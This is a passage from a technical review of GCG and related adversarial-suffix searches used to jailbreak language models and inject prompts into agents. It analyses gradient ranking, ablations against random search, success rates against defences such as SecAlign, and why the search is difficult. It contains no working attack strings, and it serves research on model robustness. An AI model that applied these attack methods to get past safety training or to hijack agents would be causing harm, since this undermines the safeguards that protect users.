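| Top 256 correct and in order, the rest random | 0.535 | 0.98 | 512 |

In the second row, the frequency of truly good tokens falls evenly from 7% above average at the top of the gradient's ranking to 7% below average at the bottom. This ranking would be almost useless to GCG. In the third row, a fifth of the shortlisted tokens belong there, about 25 times as many as expected by chance, and GCG would benefit greatly. Both rankings score 0.506, the same as Llama-2. Even a perfect shortlist would score only 0.535 if the rest of the ranking were random.

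So we can't tell from the near-chance scores whether the shortlist is good or close to chance. Wang and colleagues could find out from the losses they already computed, by counting how many of the gradient's top 256 tokens are among the true top 256.

On Llama-3, the gradient must contain some information about tokens outside GCG's usual shortlist, because it scored 0.517, while a perfect top 256 followed by a random order would score 0.511. The gradient's advantage over a random order is also probably real, at least on Llama-3. A single random ranking of 32,000 tokens typically scores within about 0.002 of 0.5, and an average over 80 rankings should be much closer. The smaller differences are less certain, because the random score of 0.498 on Mistral is further from 0.5 than this calculation predicts.

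Wang and colleagues do not say whether they measured the rankings on a starting suffix, such as GCG's usual row of exclamation marks, or on suffixes that a search had already improved. The difference could matter because many swaps may lower the loss early in a search but few do later, and a ranking that was adequate at the start could miss those few.

### Where the improving swaps rank

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, examined the top-ranked candidates separately. They searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to learn what features of text a language model represents internally rather than to attack the model.

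The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few directions from a large set, here about 16,000. Each direction, or latent, ideally responds to one recognizable pattern. One latent in the study responds to descriptions of magnets, and another to words such as "bit" and "little". The search used GCG's one-hot gradient and single-token swaps, but with a latent's activation in place of the target loss, so an improvement here means a rise in activation.

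To test the gradient, Cardoso and colleagues chose 50 latents from different layers. They had already run GCG on six prompts in parallel for each latent, and they went back to the most and least successful of the six. Following the saved course of each search, they generated 64 new swaps from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens and 64 from tokens the model predicted as likely. They recorded which swaps improved on the saved prompt. Because they kept the course of the search fixed, both kinds of swap started from the same prompts.

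Within the top 1,024, a token near rank 1,000 was about as likely to improve the loss as one near rank 1. But the best-ranked tokens produced larger improvements on average, so they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain.

For GCG, how far the best swap lowers the loss matters more than how many swaps lower it. If 40 of 512 trials lower the loss, GCG keeps the best one and discards the other 39. This suggests that GCG also loses something by ignoring the order within its shortlist, since a swap ranked 256th is as likely as the top-ranked swap to give a small gain but probably less likely to give a large one.

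The even spread applies only to the top 1,024 tokens, which are the first 0.4% of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, they found more improvements among the ranks that the gradient favoured. The ranking was therefore better than chance over the full list, even though it barely separated good tokens from bad ones near the top. A search can still use the gradient to choose a shortlist, and the weak ordering within the shortlist does little harm as long as the search tests enough of it.

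The gradient's errors were more systematic for swaps drawn from the model's own predictions. Among these swaps, improvements were most common at the top and bottom of the gradient's ranking and fairly even in between. Those at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. The linear estimate predicts the greatest harm for the bottom ranks, so it got both the sign and the size of their effect wrong. A larger batch would not recover these swaps, because GCG never shortlists tokens ranked that low.

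It is hard to tell how often this happens because Cardoso and colleagues counted improvements by rank, and those counts depend on which tokens the model proposed. Language models often predict punctuation. If most punctuation tokens rank near the bottom, many of the proposed swaps and many of the improvements would come from there, even if punctuation swaps were no better on average than others. Dividing the number of improvements at each rank by the number of swaps tried at that rank would correct for this. The uniform draws do not have this problem, and they showed no advantage for the bottom ranks.

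### How close a feature is to a jailbreak

A latent's activation and a jailbreak's target loss are both outputs of a transformer. The search changes the input in the same way for both, the embeddings are equally far apart, and the linear estimate drops the same curvature terms. The general pattern that Cardoso and colleagues found, a noisy shortlist with the largest gains near the top, could well appear in jailbreak searches too.

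In a jailbreak, though, the swapped token affects the score by a different path. Cardoso and colleagues read the activation at the last position of the prompt, so a swap at that position changes the residual stream there directly, without going through attention to another position. In a jailbreak, the markers that open the model's reply usually come after the suffix, and the model predicts the target phrase later still. Every suffix token then affects the score only through attention, the source of some of the worst errors in Kramár and colleagues' linear estimates.

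Depth also differs, since a latent in an early layer is only a few steps from the embedding, while the target loss is computed after the last layer. In Cardoso and colleagues' tests, GCG did best relative to other earlier methods on the first layers and fell slightly behind BEAST, a gradient-free search, on the last. This fits Nanda's expectation that linear estimates get worse over a longer computation, but it is weak evidence because BEAST builds its prompts from the model's own predictions and may suit late layers for that reason.

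These two differences suggest that the gradient would do worse on a jailbreak, but a third suggests it would do better. Some latents respond to a single vocabulary token, and Cardoso and colleagues compare searching for that token to looking for a needle in a haystack. A jailbreak can succeed in more ways. In their example, a prompt weakens the model's internal signal for refusal while also drawing attention away from the request. Having several routes could let a search make partial progress, whereas a latent tuned to one token allows almost none.

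Safety training teaches chatbots to avoid the agreeable opening that a jailbreak targets, but nobody trains Gemma to suppress its magnet latent. It is unclear how this difference affects the gradient's accuracy, so the proportions in *ADAPT* can't be taken as estimates for jailbreak searches, even if the overall pattern carries over.

### Which position to change

Both studies examined which token to insert, but a search must also choose which position to change. GCG picks the position at random, even though a high gradient entry for the old token lowers the linear estimate of the loss for every swap at that position.

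*Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* examined 1,000 rounds of GCG and found that the suffix with the lowest loss usually came from replacing a token whose own gradient entry was positive. The paper then restricts swaps to those positions, treating work on the others as redundant.

This measurement on a real jailbreak objective agrees with the linear estimate. Judging how informative it is would require comparing it with the share of all suffix tokens that had positive entries. If 80% of them did, choosing tokens at random would also replace one with a positive entry 80% of the time. Zero isn't a natural threshold either, since the linear estimate depends on the difference between two entries.

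### How accurate the shortlist has to be

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's computed gradient with a predicted one and keeps the rest of the method unchanged. The paper argues that the prediction need not be exact, because GCG still chooses the final swap by its true loss. How much inaccuracy a search can tolerate depends on how many improving swaps exist.

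If 1 in 100 shortlisted swaps lowers the loss, a batch of 512 independent trials has a 99% chance of including at least one that does. At 1 in 1,000, the chance is only 40%. When random tokens already lower the loss 1% of the time, a better shortlist does little to prevent wasted rounds, though it may still lead to larger improvements. If random tokens lower the loss only 0.1% of the time, a gradient that makes improving swaps ten times more common on the shortlist raises the chance of finding one in each round from 40% to 99%.

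The most useful figure would therefore be the share of shortlisted swaps that lower the true loss, compared with the same share for random swaps, at several stages of a search. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Cardoso and colleagues report this figure. The comparison must also test as many random swaps as guided ones. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of GPT-2, uses a gradient to shortlist the 50 tokens that should most increase the model's loss on a text, then measures the loss with each one to choose a replacement. It pairs each accepted swap with one random swap at the same position. The guided swap is chosen from 50 tested candidates, while the random one is a single draw, so a gap between them would partly reflect the extra testing. A fairer control would choose among 50 random tokens in the same way.

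These results also do not show whether the ranking gets better or worse with model size, because a larger model usually has more layers for errors to build up in, but also has longer embeddings and different training. The largest model in Wang and colleagues' experiment has 8 billion parameters, and Cardoso and colleagues used one with 2 billion.

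## Searches with the gradient removed

Another way to find out what the gradient contributes is an ablation, which removes the gradient from GCG and leaves the rest unchanged. In each round, the program still builds a batch of trial suffixes that each differ from the current one by one token, and moves to the one with the lowest true loss. But it draws the new tokens at random from the whole vocabulary instead of from a gradient shortlist. If the search then succeeds less often, the gradient was helping.

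To isolate the value of the gradient in GCG, a random baseline has to keep the step that selects candidates by loss. RandomToken, a baseline in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), replaces every suffix token at random in each iteration and stops if the model gives a wrong answer. It never uses the loss to choose between suffixes, so it can't build on a good one. Comparing GCG with RandomToken therefore measures the combined effect of the gradient and selection by loss.

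### What the ablation measures

Both versions test hundreds of swaps per round and choose by true loss, so the ablation measures how much the gradient adds to that search, not how accurate the gradient is. Even an informative gradient can add very little, because the best of several hundred random swaps is often good anyway.

As a rough illustration, suppose the true loss changes from random swaps are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of 512 random swaps then lies about $3.03\sigma$ below the average. Now suppose the linear estimates correlate at only 0.1 with the true changes, and the search draws its 512 trials from the 0.8% of swaps with the best estimates, as GCG does. The best trial then lies about $3.29\sigma$ below the same average. A random search would need around 1,250 trials per round to match that, so even this weak gradient would save more than half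 of the forward passes. At 512 trials each, though, the two searches differ by only $0.26\sigma$ per round.

The $0.26\sigma$ difference matters more when the average swap is more harmful. If the average swap raises the loss by $1\sigma$, the guided search lowers the loss by $2.29\sigma$ per round and the random one by $2.03\sigma$, a difference of 13%. If the average swap raises it by $2.9\sigma$, which is more likely late in a search, the reductions are $0.39\sigma$ and $0.13\sigma$, so the guided search lowers the loss three times as fast. These figures are only illustrative, because real loss changes need not follow a normal distribution. But they suggest that removing the gradient will hurt most on hard targets and in long searches.

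The two searches in an ablation also have different suffixes after the first swap, so they can't be compared round by round. The random search could catch up by happening to reach a region where the loss is easier to lower, even if each of its swaps was worse than the one the gradient would have found. Cardoso and colleagues avoided this problem by replaying saved searches.

Finally, how useful the gradient looks depends on whether the researchers give the searches with and without it the same number of rounds, the same number of forward passes or the same running time.

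### GCG against random swaps on four chatbots

Wang and colleagues ran the ablation on 200 harmful requests, half from AdvBench and half from HarmBench, another public collection. A language model judged whether the replies were harmful. The table gives the attack success rates in percent, with the random version under the name they gave it, Greedy Random.

| Search | Llama-3 8B | Llama-2 7B | Mistral-v0.3 7B | Vicuna-v1.5 7B |
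|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 500 rounds | 44.5 | 53.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Random, 500 rounds | 33.5 | 28.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| GCG, 1,000 rounds | 59.0 | 63.5 | not run | not run |
| Random, 1,000 rounds | 47.0 | 37.5 | not run | not run |

The results for Mistral and Vicuna are almost no help in judging whether the gradient is useful, because both searches succeeded on nearly every request within 500 rounds. The number of rounds each search needed would have been more informative.

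On Llama-2, GCG succeeded almost twice as often as random search after 500 rounds. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the gap of 25.5 percentage points is more than five standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance difference). On Llama-3, the gap is 11 points, a little over two standard errors.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that token gradients offer "only marginal improvement over random token selection". That description fits their rank-biased overlap scores but not the Llama-2 column of this table. It could fit Llama-3 if we account for the extra time the gradient takes. They found that a round with the gradient takes 85% longer than a round without it, so a random search can run about 925 rounds in the time GCG runs 500.

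Success rates at 925 rounds were not reported, so this comparison uses the close figures for 1,000 rounds, which gives random search a slight advantage. On Llama-3, GCG succeeds 44.5% of the time and random search 47.0%, so the gradient's advantage disappears. On Llama-2, GCG still leads by 53.5% to 37.5%, a gap of 16 points, or about three standard errors.

The Llama-3 result depends heavily on the 85% overhead, which is surprisingly high. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so computing the gradient for one suffix should take about as much as three forward passes, less than 1% of the compute needed to test 512 suffixes. An overhead of 85% suggests that each round tested far fewer suffixes or that the software handled the gradient step inefficiently. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* also found the step slow, since avoiding the backward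 pass let its version of GCG process 1.5 to 3 times as many requests in the same time. With large batches and efficient code, though, GCG would complete nearly as many rounds as the gradient-free search in the same time, and GCG won on both Llama models when the number of rounds was equal.

The table could also overstate the gradient's value, because GCG and Wang and colleagues' random search differ in more than the gradient. In each round, the random search tries random tokens at a single position, whereas GCG spreads its trials over all positions. Spreading the trials gave GCG its large lead over AutoPrompt, so it may also explain some of GCG's lead over random search.

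An appendix to the same paper gives GCG's success rate on Llama-2 after 1,000 rounds as 69.5% instead of 63.5%, without explaining the difference. The discrepancy doesn't change which search performs best, but gaps of a few points in this table deserve little weight.

### RAILS and the comparison at equal forward passes

A similar experiment on Llama-2 had a different result. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) introduced RAILS (Random Iterative Local Search), whose core is the GCG loop with random token swaps. They gave this core version and GCG each a 20-token suffix, about 250,000 loss evaluations and one final attempt per request. The core version succeeded on 42 ± 4% of requests and GCG on 45 ± 5%. They conclude that simple local search lowers the target loss as well as gradient-based search does.

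GCG's success rate here is not far from the 53.5% that Wang and colleagues found after 500 rounds. The random search did much better here than in their study, succeeding 42% of the time compared with 28.0%. Their random search may have done worse because it worked on one position at a time, a restriction that RAILS does not appear to have. But the two studies used different requests and judges, so this explanation is only plausible.

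The test is also too small to show that the two methods are equal. Nurlanov and colleagues' success rates for their full method are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests that they used 41 requests. If so, the three-point gap is about one request, and a test of this size could easily miss a ten-point advantage for the gradient.

The paper's main result is a success rate of 90.2% on Llama-2, compared with 43.9% for GCG. This looks like a victory for random search, but the full version of RAILS changes three other things:

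- It adds a stricter loss, which gives each target token a large fixed penalty until the model's own most likely tokens match all the earlier ones.
- It saves every suffix that it tests. At the end it picks 50 with the lowest loss and 50 from randomly chosen rounds, runs the model on all 100 and has a classifier check the replies for harm.
- It makes up to 20 final attempts per request, using suffixes that passed this check.

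Nurlanov and colleagues removed these parts in turn, in the same smaller test that gave 42% for the core version. The full method scored 80%, compared with 78% when allowed only one final attempt and 77% without the stricter loss. Most of the gain over the core version therefore came from choosing among the saved suffixes by their actual replies. GCG could also save and check its suffixes this way, so the comparison between 90.2% and 43.9% is not evidence about the gradient.

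It does show that the target loss is only loosely tied to success. If choosing a different suffix from the same search can almost double the success rate, success rates are a noisy way to compare how well two searches lower the loss. An ablation that also reported the final losses would be easier to interpret.

Dropping the gradient also makes it easier to search for one suffix that works on models with different vocabularies. Computing a token gradient requires the model's weights, and the gradient ranks only the tokens in that model's vocabulary. Random search needs only the model's output probabilities, so Nurlanov and colleagues could test the same text on several models and look for a suffix that works on all of them.

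### Ablations in prompt injection

Two further ablations come from work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, to make the model follow them instead of the user's instructions. The searches are similar to those for jailbreaks, but the target is usually an action or phrase that would be acceptable if the user had asked for it.

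In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) studied StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train a model to ignore instructions inside text marked as data. GCG breaks StruQ in about 60% of cases but has almost no success against SecAlign. To find out why, they compared the loss under GCG with the loss under an unguided version. The average loss curves were very close. The difference averaged 0.7, −0.1 and −0.2 in the three distributions they plotted, with standard deviations of 8.4, 3.5 and 2.5. They conclude that the gradient of the usual target loss adds little to the search.

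Comparing losses captures progress that comparing success rates misses, because a search can lower the loss without reaching the threshold for success. But an average can hide cases where one search does much better, and the largest standard deviation suggests that individual comparisons varied widely. The average curves will also be close if neither search lowers the loss much against a strong defence, regardless of how good the gradient is.

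Pandya and colleagues changed the loss instead of the way the search proposes tokens. Their attack, ASTRA, looks for tokens that draw the model's attention towards the injected instructions. It succeeded in 75% of cases on a Mistral model defended with SecAlign and 57% on a similarly defended Llama-3. Token sequences that work therefore exist for these models, so at least part of GCG's failure on them came from the target loss or from how the search used it.

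The largest apparent advantage for random search comes from Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. In a simulated workplace, they attacked an agent, a model that can use tools to read messages, send emails and edit files. A program checked the simulated environment and counted an attack as a success only if the agent had carried out the attacker's instruction. This avoids the disagreements between judges that complicate jailbreak studies.

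The agent in this ablation ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. GCG succeeded in about 25% of tests, and the version with random tokens in about 33%. If a task counts as broken when any of four separate searches succeeded, the rates were about 50% and 67%. In the study's standard set-up, each search ran for 800 rounds of 256 trials, or 204,800 in total. Each search optimized 30 tokens, half before the injected instruction and half after it, and the researchers tested each result six times.

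These numbers show no visible benefit from the gradient, but they don't establish that random tokens are better. Hofer and colleagues used tasks from two simulated settings, Slack and Workspace, but do not say how many. Their main experiments had 20 combinations of user task and attack per setting, so the ablation probably had at most 40. With 40, the gap between 50% and 67% would be about seven combinations, or roughly one and a half standard errors. Repeating the test six times reduces the noise for each combination but does not add more combinations.

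The two prompt-injection results are not fully independent either. Hofer and colleagues built their version of GCG on the code of Pandya and colleagues, so a weakness in how that code computes or uses the gradient could affect both studies. Hofer and colleagues also reject any suffix that contains characters outside a standard printable set or whose tokens change when converted to text and back. If the gradient-guided search tends to pick unusual tokens, these filters could remove more of its candidates than of the random ones.

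Hofer and colleagues suggest that the loss may be too irregular and noisy for a local gradient to help. The ablation can't confirm this, because it would give the same result if the loss were perfectly smooth but the linear estimate were inaccurate. In the earlier worked example, the loss was a simple bowl, and the gradient still ranked the worst token first.

The gradient's benefit also shows no clear pattern across targets. The calculation above suggests that the gradient should matter most where improving swaps are rare, and GCG's large lead on Llama-2 fits this, since that model was harder for random search than the other three. But SecAlign is even harder for GCG, and there the gradient added almost nothing. Differences in the code, the loss or the number of trials per round may explain this as much as differences between the models.

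### Replacing the exact gradient with a prediction

A researcher can also make the gradient less accurate instead of removing it. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* does this to save time. It uses linear regression to predict the gradient from an intermediate layer's activations in the forward pass, so the attack needs no backward pass. The rest of GCG stays the same.

The table gives the attack success rates in percent, on 320 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, a similar collection.

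| Model | HarmBench, exact | HarmBench, predicted | JailbreakBench, exact | JailbreakBench, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4 | 50.9 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2 | 19.4 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

GCG kept its success rate with the predicted gradient. None of the differences is clearly larger than chance would produce, and in the two cases where the difference exceeds two points, the predicted gradient did better.

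The prediction is probably far from exact. The paper does not report its accuracy for GCG, but it does report the accuracy of a similar predictor used in embedding-space attacks, which change the model's input vectors directly, without requiring them to correspond to any text. On Qwen2.5-3B, the cosine similarity between the predicted and exact gradients was between 0.33 and 0.43 (an angle of 65 to 71 degrees). Between 59% and 65% of the predicted gradient's entries had the right sign, compared with 50% for random guessing.

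Such errors greatly weakened the embedding-space attacks. An attack that took ten steps along the exact gradient succeeded on 72.1% of HarmBench requests with Qwen2.5-3B and 49.3% with Llama-2. With predicted gradients, the rates fell to 18.7% and 15.4%. These attacks follow the gradient directly, so an error in one step carries over into the next. GCG tests its candidates before it moves, which would explain why it can work with a much less accurate gradient.

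But the same result would follow if GCG hardly needed the gradient. The experiment cannot rule this out because it has no version of GCG that proposes random tokens and selects them by true loss. Its random baseline draws a single random suffix per request and does no search. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* says in a footnote that this baseline is not a version of GCG with random proposals. The baseline succeeded on 5.9% of HarmBench requests with Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% with Llama-2, well below either version of GCG. This shows that searching helps, but doesn't show whether the gradient contributes.

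The searches also ran for only 25 rounds, compared with 500 in GCG's original tests. They therefore covered just the early stage, when improving swaps are probably common and a poor shortlist does the least harm.

It is also unclear how much of the predicted gradient depends on the particular request. The predictor adds a correction based on the model's internal vectors to a fixed average. Its HarmBench version learned both from 16,640 suffixes, which came from GCG runs on 80 other requests and small random changes to them. If the correction is small, GCG would receive nearly the same shortlist every time, and the predictor would be little more than a list of tokens that tend to be useful in adversarial suffixes.

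A direct test would compare GCG runs of several hundred rounds, with shortlists taken from the exact gradient, the predicted gradient, the average gradient over many requests, or random tokens. If the average gradient did as well as the exact one, most of the gradient's value would come from identifying tokens that are useful in general, and the search would not need a backward pass for each new suffix.

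## The size of the search space and the roughness of the loss

In several of these ablations, GCG did little better than random swaps, and both searches failed on many requests. Better gradients might have prevented some of those failures. But even with the exact loss of every swap, the number of possible suffixes and the way the loss varies among them would make the search difficult.

### Counting the suffixes

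A 20-token suffix can take about $10^{90}$ forms, or about $10^{102}$ with Llama-3's larger vocabulary, and a full GCG attack tests 256,000 of them. Each batch of 512 covers only 0.08% of the 640,000 possible single-token swaps.

A large search space is not necessarily hard to search. There are about $10^{362{,}500}$ possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels for each of three colours, yet attacks on image models routinely succeed within a few hundred steps. The space of suffixes is also small in one sense, because twenty swaps can turn any suffix into any other.

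The size of the search space does not by itself determine how hard the search is, as two artificial losses show. Suppose each token adds a fixed amount to the loss, whatever the other tokens are. A program can then find the best token for each position separately, so it needs only 640,000 forward passes to identify the best of all $10^{90}$ suffixes. Suppose instead that one suffix has a low loss and all the others have the same high loss. A program would then have to test half of the $10^{90}$ suffixes on average to find the best one. The loss of a bad suffix helps locate a better one only in the additive case.

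The share of suffixes that work matters too. If $10^{80}$ of them triggered the unwanted output, that would be only one in ten billion, and random sampling would need about that many trials to find one. If one in 100,000 worked, random sampling would probably find one within GCG's usual number of trials. The share for a typical jailbreak is unknown. In the gradient-prediction experiment described above, a single random suffix succeeded on 8.1% of requests to Llama-2, so working suffixes may be common for a few requests. However, the model might have answered some of those requests without any suffix.

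### A theorem about the worst case

Wang and colleagues prove that finding the best input to a language model is NP-hard if we assume nothing about the model. That means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No one knows an algorithm that solves all cases of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

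The proof hides a known hard problem inside a neural network. That problem starts with a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three conditions with "or", such as "A or B or not C". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. (This format is called 3CNF, for three-part conjunctive normal form.)

Wang and colleagues give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, the network adds $A$, $B$ and $1 - C$, then clips the sum so that it can't exceed 1:

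$$s(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$$

ReLU is a standard activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The result is 1 if at least one of the three conditions holds and 0 otherwise. The network outputs minus the sum of the results for all $k$ clauses, so its output can reach $-k$ only if every clause is true. A program that could always find the lowest output could therefore decide whether any such formula has a solution. Since the theorem allows any architecture, this small network can be part of a language model and control the probability of the target phrase.

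The theorem rules out a fast method that works on every model, but it doesn't establish whether Llama-2 is a hard case. Training didn't produce the network in the proof, and nothing suggests that chatbots encode difficult logic puzzles in their response to a suffix. Ordinary software solves many of the large logic formulas of this kind that come up in practice, although the general problem is NP-hard.

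NP-hardness also describes how effort grows with input length, whereas a jailbreak suffix usually has a fixed length. And an attacker can often accept an input that isn't the best possible. In the proof's network, a random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8 if the clause's three variables are different, so an attacker who needed only 85% of the clauses in a long formula would usually succeed on the first try. The search is hard when the attacker must satisfy the last few clauses as well.

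The same network also gives an extreme example of a misleading relaxation. If the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, setting them all to 0.5 gives every clause a sum of 1.5, which the network clips to 1. The output is then $-k$ whether or not the formula has a solution, so the relaxed problem is trivial and solving it gives no information about the discrete one.

### When greedy search has a guarantee

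Lei, Wu and colleagues had already proved a similar hardness result for text classifiers in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018). They also looked for conditions that make the problem easier. In their attack, each word has a short list of possible replacements, and the attacker may change at most $m$ words. Let $f(S)$ be the highest score for the wrong category that the attacker can reach by changing only words in the set $S$.

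The function is submodular if it has diminishing returns. For any set $X$ contained in a larger set $Y$, and any further word $w$,

$$f(X \cup \{w\}) - f(X) \ge f(Y \cup \{w\}) - f(Y)$$

so permission to change one more word helps less when the attacker can already change many others. A greedy method that adds the most useful word each time then reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

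Lei and colleagues proved this property for two kinds of network, but not for transformers. The first is a simplified convolutional network, which scans a text through windows of a few words. The proof requires that the windows don't overlap, that the final weights aren't negative, and that the attacker considers only replacements that raise the response of every filter. The second is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and has a single number as its memory.

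Transformers probably often violate the condition of diminishing returns. In Nanda's example of recalling facts about Bill Gates, either name alone has little effect, but the two together have a large one. The guarantee also concerns which words to change when only a few may be changed. A jailbreak search is allowed to change every position in its suffix, so the difficulty is in choosing which tokens to put there.

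The same paper's experiments used ordinary networks that its theorems don't cover. Lei and colleagues used the gradient to pick up to five words per round and tried combinations of replacements for them. With at most 20% of the words changed, this fooled a fake-news classifier on 45.4% of articles, compared with 28.4% for a greedy search that changed one word at a time and 12.8% for choosing replacements directly by gradient. Testing words jointly can capture interactions that a one-word search misses. But the classifier switched off a random 5% of its units on each run, and Lei and colleagues think this noise partly explains the gap, because it can hide the effect of a single replacement.

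### What roughness means

A loss over suffixes can be rough in three related ways. It can have many local minima, where no single swap lowers the loss even though better suffixes exist. The result of a search can depend heavily on where it starts and which swaps it tries. And tokens can interact, so the effect of a swap depends on the rest of the suffix.

Local minima require interaction. If every token added a fixed amount to the loss, any suffix short of the best would have at least one position with the wrong token, and correcting it would lower the loss. With interaction, that can fail even for two positions. Suppose the loss takes these values:

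| | Old second token | New second token |
|---|---|---|
| Old first token | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| New first token | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Starting from the two old tokens, either swap alone raises the loss by 0.2, and both together remove it entirely.

This kind of roughness is separate from the curvature within one swap that makes the gradient inaccurate. Every loss over suffixes has a relaxation in which the token gradient is exact for single swaps. In this relaxation, each position has a probability for every token, tokens are drawn independently, and the relaxed loss is the average loss of the resulting suffixes. This average is linear in the probabilities at any one position, so at a real suffix the linear estimate of each single swap equals its true loss change. Computing this gradient would take a forward pass for every swap, so it saves no work over testing the swaps directly, but even an exact gradient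 leaves all the local minima in place. A loss without interactions between positions has no local minimum worse than the global one, even if the gradient ranks tokens badly.

### A search that stops improving

Researchers often infer that a search has reached a local minimum when it stops making progress. Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a conceptual drawing of a greedy search caught in a poor region. By first attacking weakened copies of the model, they also reached lower losses than GCG on requests where GCG had failed, and they take this as a sign that their method avoids local optima. The lower losses prove that GCG had missed better suffixes, but not whether it was at a local minimum or had not tried the right swap.

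The loss can stop falling before the search reaches a local minimum, because each batch covers so few neighbours. Suppose 100 of the 640,000 single swaps would lower the loss. A random batch of 512 has only an 8% chance of including one of them, so the search would go about 13 rounds on average between improvements, and the loss curve would look flat. GCG also can't strictly come to rest at a local minimum, since it moves to the best trial even when that trial is worse than the current suffix.

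Testing every single-token swap at the end of a failed search would show whether any of them lowers the loss for that suffix. This would take 640,000 forward passes, two and a half times as many as the attack itself. Wang and colleagues used 2.56 million passes to rank tokens for Llama-2, enough to test every such swap for four suffixes.

An indirect test is to let the search accept worse suffixes on purpose. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, did this with T-GCG, which borrows from simulated annealing, a method that accepts some uphill moves in order to escape local minima. T-GCG draws the next suffix from the batch with probability proportional to

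$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta \ell_b}{T_2}\right)$$

where $\Delta \ell_b$ is the gap between the loss of trial $b$ and the lowest loss in the batch, and $T_2$ is a temperature. A higher temperature makes a poor trial more likely to win. T-GCG also draws its shortlist at random, with a preference for tokens that the gradient favours.

On Llama-3.2-1B, the lower temperature setting succeeded on 37.8% of requests and the higher on 31.8%, according to GPT-4o, compared with 39.9% for plain GCG. If local minima were the main obstacle, we might expect some improvement, so this result counts slightly against that explanation. The test is weak, though, because the search stayed close to greedy and the runs lasted only 200 rounds. Tan and colleagues set the temperature to 0.005 or 0.01 times the current loss. At a loss of 2 and the lower setting, a trial only 0.05 worse than the best is about 150 times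 less likely to be chosen.

### Repeated runs and different starts

Cardoso and colleagues measured the variation between searches directly, though their searches targeted feature activation in Gemma 2 2B rather than a jailbreak loss. They chose 50 latents, more of them hard than easy, from the last three layers they studied, and ran GCG six times on each. Three runs started from one model-generated prompt and three from one prompt of random tokens.

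Each result is a fraction of the latent's strongest activation on a large collection of ordinary text. Among runs with the same start, the median gap between the best and worst was 0.20, which would correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 0.12 if the results were normally distributed. One GCG run is therefore a noisy measure of what the method can achieve on a given target, at least for these latents.

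Cardoso and colleagues attribute the gap to local minima. Identical starts led to different results, which shows that the path matters, but this could also happen on a smooth loss if the runs stopped early. Their GCG tested only 32 candidates per round for each prompt, so the swaps it found depended largely on luck. Two runs on a loss without interactions would also differ after a short search, but they would converge on the same optimum if they continued. Longer runs would show whether the gap closes.

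The starting prompt may also have mattered, since the model-generated one gave the better result in 62% of configurations. If each latent counts as one configuration, that is 31 out of 50, less than two standard errors from an even split. Cardoso and colleagues also chose these two prompts because they did best and worst among six in an earlier benchmark that included the same latents. The experiment tested only one starting prompt of each kind, so it can't show that model-generated starts are better in general.

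*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe et al., 2023) reports a larger effect. For each of 100 natural prompts, the study sampled 100 replies from Vicuna-7B and used GCG to search for a different prompt that made those replies likely. Some searches started from arbitrary tokens and others from a prompt that GPT-4 had suggested after reading the replies. The searches that started from GPT-4's suggestion gave the closer match for 90% of the prompts.

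Much of this apparently strong dependence on the starting point could come from a head start. Before any search, GPT-4's suggestions were about as good as the results of the searches from arbitrary tokens, which beat them on only 54% of prompts. A search that starts where another ends should do better whether the loss is rough or smooth. A fairer comparison would let the searches from arbitrary tokens run until they stopped improving.

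One proposed remedy is to favour fluent text, in the hope of smoothing over narrow local optima in regions of gibberish. Cardoso and colleagues added a penalty for improbable text to GCG and tried four strengths. Stronger penalties lowered activations across the whole set of latents. Some drop in activation was likely anyway because a penalty changes the search objective, but the experiment does not support the idea that fluency makes the search easier.

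### Changing one token in a finished prompt

It is easier to measure how sharply a model's behaviour changes when its prompt changes slightly. Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens of a prompt, one at a time, with a placeholder for an unknown token. They measured the resulting change in the model's distribution of replies using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The change was generally larger for optimized prompts than for natural ones, especially in Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2. Very few tokens in these models' optimized prompts could be replaced without effect, even though many looked meaningless.

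So a single swap can undo much of what a search has achieved. This measurement is evidence that the loss rises steeply around the selected prompt, but it doesn't show that the loss has many local minima. A single deep valley would give the same result, because GCG selects a prompt for its low loss and most changes to such a prompt should make it worse. The placeholder is also only one of the many thousands of tokens that could go in each position.

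The results of shuffling the tokens were more mixed. In Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma, optimized prompts depended less on word order than natural ones. In Mistral they depended on it more, and in Vicuna there was no clear difference. Order-dependent interactions between tokens are therefore not a consistent feature of optimized prompts, and they may differ as much between model families as between optimized and natural prompts.

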